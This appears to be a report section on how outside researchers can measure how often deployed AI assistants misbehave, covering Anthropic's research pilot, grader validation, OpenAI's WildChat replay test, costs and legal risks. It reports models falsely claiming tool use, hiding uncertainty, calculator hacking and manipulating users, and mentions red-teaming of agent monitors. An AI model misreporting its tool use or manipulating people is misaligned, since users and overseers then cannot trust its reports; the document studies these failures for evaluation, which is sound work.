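METR wanted to know how much time coding agents save. In an earlier experiment, AI tools had slowed experienced developers by 20%. METR (2026) explained in February that a newer experiment was producing unreliable results because more and more developers refused to work without AI. In another post that month, METR (2026) tried a method that needs fewer resources, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared this with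 the time people had spent. Estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold.

The pilot let METR apply this approach to about 250,000 sessions from members of the public. Anthropic chose a period that included the release of a new Claude model so that METR could compare it with the previous one. The preliminary results suggest that newer models save significantly more time. METR also checked Claude's estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation.

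Correlation is a weak test here. If Claude estimated that every task would take twice as long as it really would, its estimates would correlate perfectly with the true times, but the estimated time saving would be double its real size. A comparison between two models would still hold if Claude overestimated equally for both, but the overestimates may differ if people give the newer model harder tasks.

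### No mention of an ethics board

Neither the main text of Stanford's paper nor its appendix of questions mentions IRB review. Anthropic's account describes legal and privacy review but no ethics committee. A board may still have reviewed the project, and the Oxford and METR write-ups may yet report one. Stanford may also not have been required to seek review, because under US rules a university is probably not "engaged" in a study if its staff help design it and receive only grouped results.

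A board could still have asked useful questions. Oxford's study examined the emotions of people who had not agreed to take part. Anthropic also gives its Safeguards team, which enforces its rules, grouped results that reveal violations. These results don't identify anyone, but a board would want to know that Anthropic can use research results in enforcement. The partners in the invented study should publish their board's decision, even if the board decides that the study needs no review.

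### Why the results are not misbehaviour rates

In its guidance to partners on interpreting the results, Anthropic strongly recommends against treating groups from open-ended questions as precise measurements of how common a behaviour is. Two runs on the same data will produce different groups. The system may split one behaviour across several groups if Claude words its answers differently, or merge several behaviours into one group. It also puts each conversation in a single group, although roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic.

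If researchers ask what Claude did wrong and give it no way to answer "nothing", it will name some fault, however small, in every conversation. In case (b), it would report faults in all 500 conversations that mention suicide, even if Claude had answered 490 of the users well.

The descriptions also tend to make behaviour sound worse than it is. Anthropic's instructions to Claude slightly favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour, because the company built the tool partly to find misuse. Claude also chooses harsh wording of its own, and can describe agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy" or a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". This helps in finding problems but would inflate a misbehaviour rate.

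The Stanford study avoided some of these problems. Most of its main results come from questions with fixed categories, usually including "not applicable", and Claude answered the questions about friction only after deciding that there was some. One sign that Claude applied the categories consistently is that it rated 12% of assessable tasks as high-stakes, or about 8% of all conversations, and identified 7.8% of conversations as high-stakes when answering a separate yes-or-no question.

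Consistent labels can still be wrong, and the evidence that these are right is thin. For each question, the team labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared its labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. They agreed 56% of the time. The team then rewrote the questions until they agreed on every one of the same conversations. Even if the ten had been new, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%, since

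0.74^10 ≈ 0.05

The team had adjusted its questions to fit those ten conversations, so the score is even weaker evidence about other conversations. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the labels against the Claude conversations themselves.

Their next test measured how evenly the answers spread across the categories, on 10,000 WildChat conversations. The measure is normalised entropy:

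H = −Σ *p* log *p* / log *K*

Here *p* is the share of conversations in each category and *K* is the number of categories. A score of 0 means every conversation got the same label, and 1 means all the labels were equally common. Stanford's main questions scored about 0.75 to 0.80. A high score helps when the aim is to describe variety, but a grader that chose labels at random would score 1. A perfect yes-or-no grader for a failure that occurs in 0.2% of conversations would score only 0.02, so this test would exclude questions about rare failures, which a safety evaluation needs.

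In Stanford's data, hallucination, in which a model invents information, was the source of 8.3% of friction, or about 4% of all conversations. The 4% doesn't measure how often Claude hallucinates, because the question asked what had caused visible trouble and would often miss an invention that the user believed. Most false claims to have searched the web, the subject of case (a), are probably of this kind. The 4% could also be too high, because Claude may have blamed a hallucination when the user was mistaken.

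### What cases (a) and (b) would need

For case (a), the partners could keep the pilot's tool but would have to change the question, the test of the grader and the rule on reading. Claude would record whether the assistant claims to have used a tool ("yes", "no" or "unclear"), and a program would count the tool calls. The pilot's output included tables that cross the answers to two questions. A table of this kind could show how many conversations contain a claim but no call, which at GPT-5.4's rate would be about 517 in a sample of 250,000.

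The table would miss a conversation in which the assistant searched once and later falsely claimed a second search. To catch such cases, the program would have to match each claimed search to an actual search call. This would require adding a step to the system, because the pilot's questions applied to whole conversations.

WildChat can't serve as the test set for this grader because its chatbots had no web search. It was a poor guide even for the pilot, since it leans towards casual and creative use. Anthropic says that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. Anthropic's own researchers deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks, but outsiders would have needed another privacy review for each new attempt. The evaluator could instead hold several hundred conversations with the assistant, keep the tool records, and edit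 some replies to include false claims. It would then know the right label for each conversation and could measure the grader's missed failures and false alarms before the full run.

The partners would also need someone from outside the company with permission to read a sample of flagged conversations. If the grader caught every failure and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would flag about 770 conversations, a third of them by mistake. The reader could check a random 200 of these in about ten hours and estimate the share of correct flags to within about seven percentage points. The pilot's rules made this impossible, so Anthropic would have to run the study under different rules or ask some users for permission.

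Case (b) would need larger changes. The tool already supports an initial screening question, so Claude could select the conversations that mention suicide and then judge only those. Clinicians should write the categories. These might separate answers that describe a method from those that ignore the danger or are merely cold, and should include "adequate" and "can't tell". The clinicians would also label a test set, perhaps from donated chats, because WildChat contains too few such conversations. A grader that agrees with them on clear cases but not on cold answers could still be useful, as long as the partners report only the categories that passed.

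Case (b) also needs a sample about ten times the size of the pilot's, so Anthropic would have to process about 2.4 million conversations and exempt the main count from the minimum group size. It would also have to let clinicians read some of the most private conversations it holds. Anthropic has reason to refuse, and the pilot is little help in predicting its decision because none of the three teams needed such access.

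Speed is another limitation. The first results appeared about six months after the partnerships began, and Stanford's paper is dated November, nine months after they began. An accurate safety finding may still arrive too late to protect the people who used the model in April. The partners therefore need the early-warning rule in their agreement, however good the final report is.

### Whether it was the first, and whether it was independent

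Anthropic believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. MIT researchers had worked with OpenAI on such data for Phang, Chan and colleagues' *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), but OpenAI's staff led that study, so it doesn't disprove a claim about independent studies. "Run" somewhat overstates the outside researchers' role, because Anthropic's staff operated the tool. The claim is reasonable if it means that outsiders chose the questions and controlled the conclusions.

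Anthropic also says it achieved its aim of protecting the researchers' independence. There is good evidence that their conclusions were independent. The contract limited the company's grounds for objecting, and Shao and colleagues state that they worked independently and that the findings are theirs alone. Anthropic also published the exact outputs the teams received, so anyone can check whether the conclusions follow from the numbers. That is more than most company data projects offer, and the invented study should do the same.

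The researchers had much less independence over their evidence. Anthropic drew the samples, its model did the grading, and its staff decided what to remove. Its staff also helped Stanford's lead author refine and validate the questions. The observer for Facebook's election study called the academics' position "independence by permission" because they relied on the company in a similar way.

METR's study shows that this closeness also has benefits. Its proposal resembled research that Anthropic's economists were already doing for *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Anthropic put the two teams in touch and says both improved their work. Outside findings on the same subject are a valuable check on the company's own findings, but only if the two teams make their main choices separately. In the invented study, the evaluator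 should decide what counts as a failure before it talks to the developer's researchers about their definition.

The freedom to publish inconvenient findings is still untested, because none of the early results is very inconvenient. The redactions may also have been light because of the topics studied. In METR's separate investigation of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A misbehaviour rate is less commercially sensitive than the speed of a company's research, but it could be far more embarrassing than a finding about how people learn. The partners therefore can't assume that a safety study would be treated like the pilot, and should write the pilot's best terms into their own contract.

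## What such a study costs, and what a small group can do without it

In its pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic supplied the data, the lawyers and most of the computing, and a full paper still took about nine months. A small group that wants to measure a misbehaviour rate without that help first needs to know which of these resources it could buy.

| Resource | Why the study needs it | Can money buy it? |
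|---|---|---|
| Permission | Only the developer holds conversations from all its users. | No |
| Lawyers and privacy staff | One sample can fall under the laws of several countries. | Yes, by the hour |
| Secure systems | A leak would harm users and probably end the developer's cooperation. | Mostly, though careful habits take time to learn |
| Computing | A grader reads every conversation, and a replay also generates new answers. | Yes |
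| Validated graders | An untested grader can give a rate that is wrong by a factor of ten. | Partly. A group can pay people to label test conversations, but those may differ from real traffic. |
| Chain of thought | Some deception is visible only in the model's reasoning. | Not for most commercial models. A group can read it in open models that it runs itself. |
| Time | Models change while the partners negotiate. | Partly. More staff can speed up the analysis but not the developer's legal review. |
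| Bargaining power | The developer can walk away and keep its records. | No. It comes from reputation, public pressure or law. |

Two short projects show that permission matters most. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results from OpenAI, where one person from METR and one from Redwood Research had also spent three weeks. Many research groups could pay one person for three weeks, but few could get permission to do this work.

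Security incidents can bring unplanned costs. METR investigated with outside security consultants after attackers stole one of its access keys in March (METR, 2026). A nonprofit with five employees should set aside some money for such an investigation.

### What the computing costs

Developers charge for their models by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. Anthropic's *Pricing* in mid-November 2026 listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose a group replays 1 million conversations with this model. If the opening of each conversation is 3,000 tokens long and each new answer is 800, the cost is:

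- input: 3 billion tokens × $4 per million = $12,000
- output: 0.8 billion tokens × $20 per million = $16,000

Generating the answers therefore costs $28,000. Grading them for 20 behaviours separately costs $520,000, nearly 19 times as much. For each grading, the grader reads 4,000 tokens (the conversation, the new answer and about 200 tokens of instructions) and writes 500, which costs 2.6 cents. Checking 1 million answers for 20 behaviours takes 20 million gradings.

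The group can reduce this cost. Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait, and much less for text that its system has recently processed. The group can also ask about all 20 behaviours in one request, or use Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The table assumes that a combined request has 7,800 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens.

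| Method of grading 1 million answers for 20 behaviours | Cost |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, one behaviour at a time | $520,000 |
| The same, at half price for work that can wait | $260,000 |
| The same at full price, but reusing the stored conversation for each behaviour | $249,000 |
| Opus 5.5, all 20 behaviours in one request | $61,200 |
| The same, at half price | $30,600 |
| Haiku 5.5, one behaviour at a time | $13,000 |
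| Haiku 5.5, all 20 behaviours in one request | $1,530 |

The cheapest method costs 340 times less than the most expensive, but it may be less accurate. A grader that applies 20 definitions at once may miss some of them, or its result for one behaviour may affect its result for the next. The group should try both methods on a few thousand labelled conversations before choosing one.

A cheap grader can also raise so many false flags that human checking becomes useless. For a failure that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 answers, raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5% cuts the share of correct flags from 9% to about 2%. A person who reads 200 flagged answers will then find about four real failures, too few for a usable estimate. It is better to have Haiku grade everything and Opus recheck the flags. If Haiku flags 1% of the 20 million gradings, the recheck adds $5,200, for a total of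 $18,200. The recheck can't catch failures that Haiku missed, so the group still has to test Haiku on known failures.

The length of the grader's output is the least certain assumption here. Williams and colleagues ran their graders at high reasoning effort, and developers charge for hidden reasoning tokens as output. If Opus writes 3,000 tokens per grading instead of 500, grading one behaviour at a time costs $1.52 million. A pilot on 1,000 answers would cost a few hundred dollars and show the real length.

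A group can choose a cheap grader, but it has to replay the conversations on the model it wants to study, whatever that model's price. At the prices in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), the same million answers would cost $14,000 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and $56,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra. TecAdmin also notes that Google uses data from the free tier of its Gemini 4 Hydrogen model to improve its products, and a service with those terms is unsuitable for donated chats.

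The invented study needs far less computing. For case (a), false claims about tools, grading 50,000 stored conversations with Opus costs $1,300. For case (b), bad answers to users who mention suicide, Haiku can search 2.4 million conversations for about $1,560, and Opus can grade the 4,700 it finds for about $120. At list prices, computing for both cases costs about $3,000.

### Staff and legal time

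The next table compares the invented study with a replay that a small group could run by itself on 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat dataset. The rates are assumptions that a group should replace with its own: $15,000 a month for research and privacy staff, including overheads, $500 an hour for lawyers and $150 an hour for clinicians.

| Item | Joint study of both cases | WildChat replay of one model |
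|---|---|---|
| Researcher and engineer | 12 months each: $360,000 | 4 months each: $120,000 |
| Statistician | 3 months: $45,000 | 1 month: $15,000 |
| Privacy specialist | 3 months: $45,000 | None |
| Lawyers | 300 hours: $150,000 | 20 hours: $10,000 |
| Clinicians | 200 hours: $30,000 | 40 hours: $6,000 |
| Ethics review and oversight body | $55,000 | None |
| Secure equipment and testing | $40,000 | $5,000 |
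| Computing | $3,000 | $27,000 |
| **Total** | **$728,000** | **$183,000** |

The replay's computing figure covers grading 20 behaviours separately, at the half-price rate for work that doesn't need immediate results. Computing makes up less than 1% of the joint study's budget. The lawyers, privacy specialist, oversight and security together cost $290,000, or 40% of the total, before any measurement begins. The table leaves out what the developer must pay its own lawyers and the engineers who prepare the records.

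Salaries could push the total much higher. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has advertised jobs at up to $503,000 a year. Paying one person that much for a year would take more than two-thirds of the joint study's budget.

### What evaluators have to spend

METR could easily afford the joint study. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, enough for nearly a hundred studies of this size. Two years earlier, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reported a much smaller sum, about $17 million for METR from a $38 million award for joint work with the research organisation RAND.

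The UK government's AI Security Institute has even more money. Its *About* page reports funding of £66 million per financial year (about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. The government promised the institute an additional £120 million in October, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). DSIT, its parent department, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers.

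Academic grants are much smaller. The UK government's £5 million Challenge Fund for AI security research launched with grants of up to £200,000 (about $268,000) per project. That would cover the WildChat replay but little more than a third of the joint study. Small nonprofits work with similar amounts. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable donations, describes grants of $500,000 to the safety group FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, which is running a six-month task force on manipulation by AI.

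People in the field disagree about whether money is the main obstacle. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says it is to a degree, and asks who will pay evaluators and on what business model (CNBC, also published by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that her organisation lacked talent, not money. Both are probably right, but about different evaluators. METR has about 35 employees and struggles to hire more, while a university team with one grant may struggle to keep its only engineer.

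A study's funding sources affect how far readers can trust its result. METR relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and won't accept gifts made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. It does accept free tokens from developers, which could be worth more than $500,000 for one large replay at the list prices above. An evaluator in this position should publish the value of the tokens it receives.

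### OpenAI's test of WildChat as a substitute

Williams and colleagues, who developed OpenAI's replay method, also tested whether outsiders could use it without the company's logs. For each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they took 100,000 random conversations from WildChat and had the model write a new final answer to each one. They graded the answers for the same kinds of misbehaviour as before, then compared the rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

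On average, the WildChat estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.44, and estimates from recent production conversations by a factor of 1.75. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.000142), but it is surprisingly small given that the WildChat conversations were two or three years old. If a group's WildChat replay gives a rate of 10 per 100,000, an average error would mean the real rate is about 4 or 24 per 100,000. With production data, it would be about 6 or 18.

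The method is less useful for ranking models. Replaying WildChat conversations correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.0025), but still wrong more than a third of the time. A small difference in a WildChat replay is not enough evidence to tell a regulator that one model is safer than another.

Williams and colleagues then hid the chain of thought from the graders, since outsiders can't normally see it. This affects only the grading of deception and similar misbehaviour, because the graders for disallowed content never used the reasoning. The average error rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.115), but with so few categories the test could easily have missed a real effect. In a companion analysis of five models, Sheahan and Carroll found a similar small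 rise, from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error roughly tripled for one failure, hiding uncertainty from the user.

Some errors are also much larger than the averages suggest. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For an estimate of 10 per 100,000, that range is about 0.9 to 110 per 100,000.

The errors were worst for the six categories most closely tied to agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools. Sheahan and Carroll put them at about 37 times the errors in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with an overall average of 2.44, most likely because Sheahan and Carroll used raw ratios, which become enormous when one of the rates is near zero, whereas Williams and colleagues adjusted the counts to prevent this. Lying about tools is one of the six categories, so WildChat is probably a poor guide to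 case (a). However, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, a failure of this type, was about as common in the WildChat replay as in real use.

OpenAI ran the test itself, and no outsider can repeat it because only OpenAI has the real rates. The company also has a reason to welcome the result, since a good public substitute weakens the argument for sharing its logs. However, Sheahan and Carroll report where the method failed and ask other developers to test public datasets against their own traffic. The results cover only chat, and they may not apply to other companies' models because the WildChat conversations were with OpenAI's models. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

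A small group should expect larger errors than OpenAI's. OpenAI generated its answers with the same safety systems it uses in ChatGPT, while an outsider who pays for API access gets the model without ChatGPT's standing instructions and perhaps without some of its filters. The work will also become harder to repeat exactly once OpenAI shuts down GPT-5 and o3 in its API, which TecAdmin says will happen on 11 December 2026. Both were among the five models in the companion analysis, and GPT-5 was also the grader.

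Sheahan and Carroll also ran a cheaper comparison that a small group could copy. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked a grader whether it found anything wrong with each answer. At Opus prices and the token counts above, this would cost about $8,000. The resulting ranking agreed with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations, on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This agreement doesn't show that either test predicts how models behave in real use, and Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may just reflect a model's general quality.

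### Published data, consortia and consented panels

Grouped data that developers have already released, such as the outputs from Anthropic's pilot, cost nothing and need no permission. A small group can use them to check published conclusions and to write realistic test prompts, because they show what people use the assistant for. But the group can't use them to work out how often a failure occurs if nobody counted it.

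A consortium lets small groups share the costs that don't depend on the number of researchers. If five groups split the $290,000 for lawyers, privacy, oversight and security, each pays $58,000. They also have more bargaining power, because a developer that turns them away has to explain itself to five organisations. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says METR helped to launch the AI Evaluator Forum, which produced the minimum standard for access agreements. The forum would be a natural place to look for partners. According to Founders Pledge, FAR.AI's grant pays for tests it is developing for a European AI Office consortium on manipulation. The drawback of a consortium is that a leak by one member could end access for all of them.

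A group that can't get access to the developer's records can still recruit a panel of users who consent in advance to share their chats over several months, rather than handing over past chats in a one-off data donation. The researchers can compare the same people before and after a new model is released, and ask them about a conversation while they still remember it. But people who know that a researcher will read their chats may leave out what the researcher wants to study.

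Suppose 1,000 people each share 30 conversations a month for six months, and the group pays each person $10 a month. For $60,000, the group would get 180,000 conversations. At GPT-5.4's rate, about 372 of them would misstate or invent a tool result. With a correlation of 0.01 between conversations from the same person, the margin of error would be about 17% of the estimated rate, which is good enough for case (a). For case (b), about 360 conversations would mention suicide, and about seven of those would contain a bad answer. That would give the group examples, but not a useful estimate of the rate.

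### Terms of service and safe harbours

A group that works without the developer's permission may break the product's terms of service. These commonly forbid users from bypassing safeguards, requesting certain kinds of content or automatically collecting data from the consumer app. Even replaying WildChat prompts is a problem, because 100,000 of them could include about 6,000 sexual ones, given the dataset's share of sexual content. That many sexual prompts from one account would look much like abuse to an automated monitoring system.

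Prosecution is the least likely consequence in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), a federal court held that researchers who broke websites' terms of service to test for discrimination would not commit a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in another case a year later. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy is about security flaws, so a study of cold answers to distressed users may not qualify.

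Losing access is much more likely, and it can end a study immediately. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that shared the adverts they saw with the researchers. Facebook said a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order required it to protect privacy, but an FTC official publicly rejected that explanation. The volunteers' consent didn't protect the project, so a panel is safer if members use the assistant's own export function than if they install software that copies their chats.

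A company can also sue. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over hate speech research that involved collecting data from the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that X was trying to punish the centre for its speech. X appealed. The legal bills from such a case could force a small group to close even if it won.

To reduce these risks, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would commit them not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report dangerous flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. Developers can't easily tell a researcher from someone who only claims to be one, so a university or another trusted body could vet researchers in advance. Anyone whose account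 was suspended could appeal.

The main objection is that attackers would pose as researchers. Vetting by an outside body answers much of this objection, and the promise would cover only people who followed the rules. A stronger criticism is that a voluntary promise leaves the developer to decide who acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to some academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal, but Longpre and colleagues thought the wording was still ambiguous.

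Copyright law is unlikely to solve the problem. In 2024, researchers asked for an exemption from the US ban on breaking digital locks so they could test generative AI for bias and other faults. The Copyright Office recommended against it, partly because the obstacles they described, such as account suspensions, came from the companies' control of their own platforms.

Until more developers offer safe harbours, a group should ask for written permission before sending any prompts. The request should name the account, the number of prompts and the kinds of content. If the developer refuses or doesn't reply, a lawyer can compare the plan with the developer's terms; the replay budget includes 20 hours for this. Even a complete safe harbour would protect only model testing, and wouldn't give anyone access to users' conversations.

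### Which claims each option supports

| Option | What a group can claim | What it can't claim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tests of the product | The assistant fails in this way, on these prompts. | How often users encounter the failure |
| WildChat replay | A failure in ordinary chat is roughly this common. | A precise rate, or anything about agents |
| Published grouped data | People use the assistant for these purposes, or a published conclusion doesn't follow from the data. | The rate of a failure that the developer didn't count |
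| Consented panel | A common failure occurs this often among the members, and became more or less frequent after a release. | The rate among all users, or the rate of a rare failure |
| Consortium with access to logs | The deployed model fails this often in the traffic that the consortium could sample. | The rate in traffic that the developer left out |

Even the most modest claim in the table can lead a company to change its product. FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful views, and didn't need to know how many users had asked them to. According to Founders Pledge, Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, but refused the same request when someone made it directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

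If the developer in the invented study refuses to take part, the university and the nonprofit could use a panel for case (a) and direct tests for case (b). For the tests, clinicians could write 500 opening messages in which a user mentions suicide openly or only hints at it, and the team could send them to the assistant. If two clinicians spent ten minutes on each answer, the review would cost about $25,000. The team could then report how many of the 500 answers were bad and which kinds of message led to them, but not how many real users had received such an answer.
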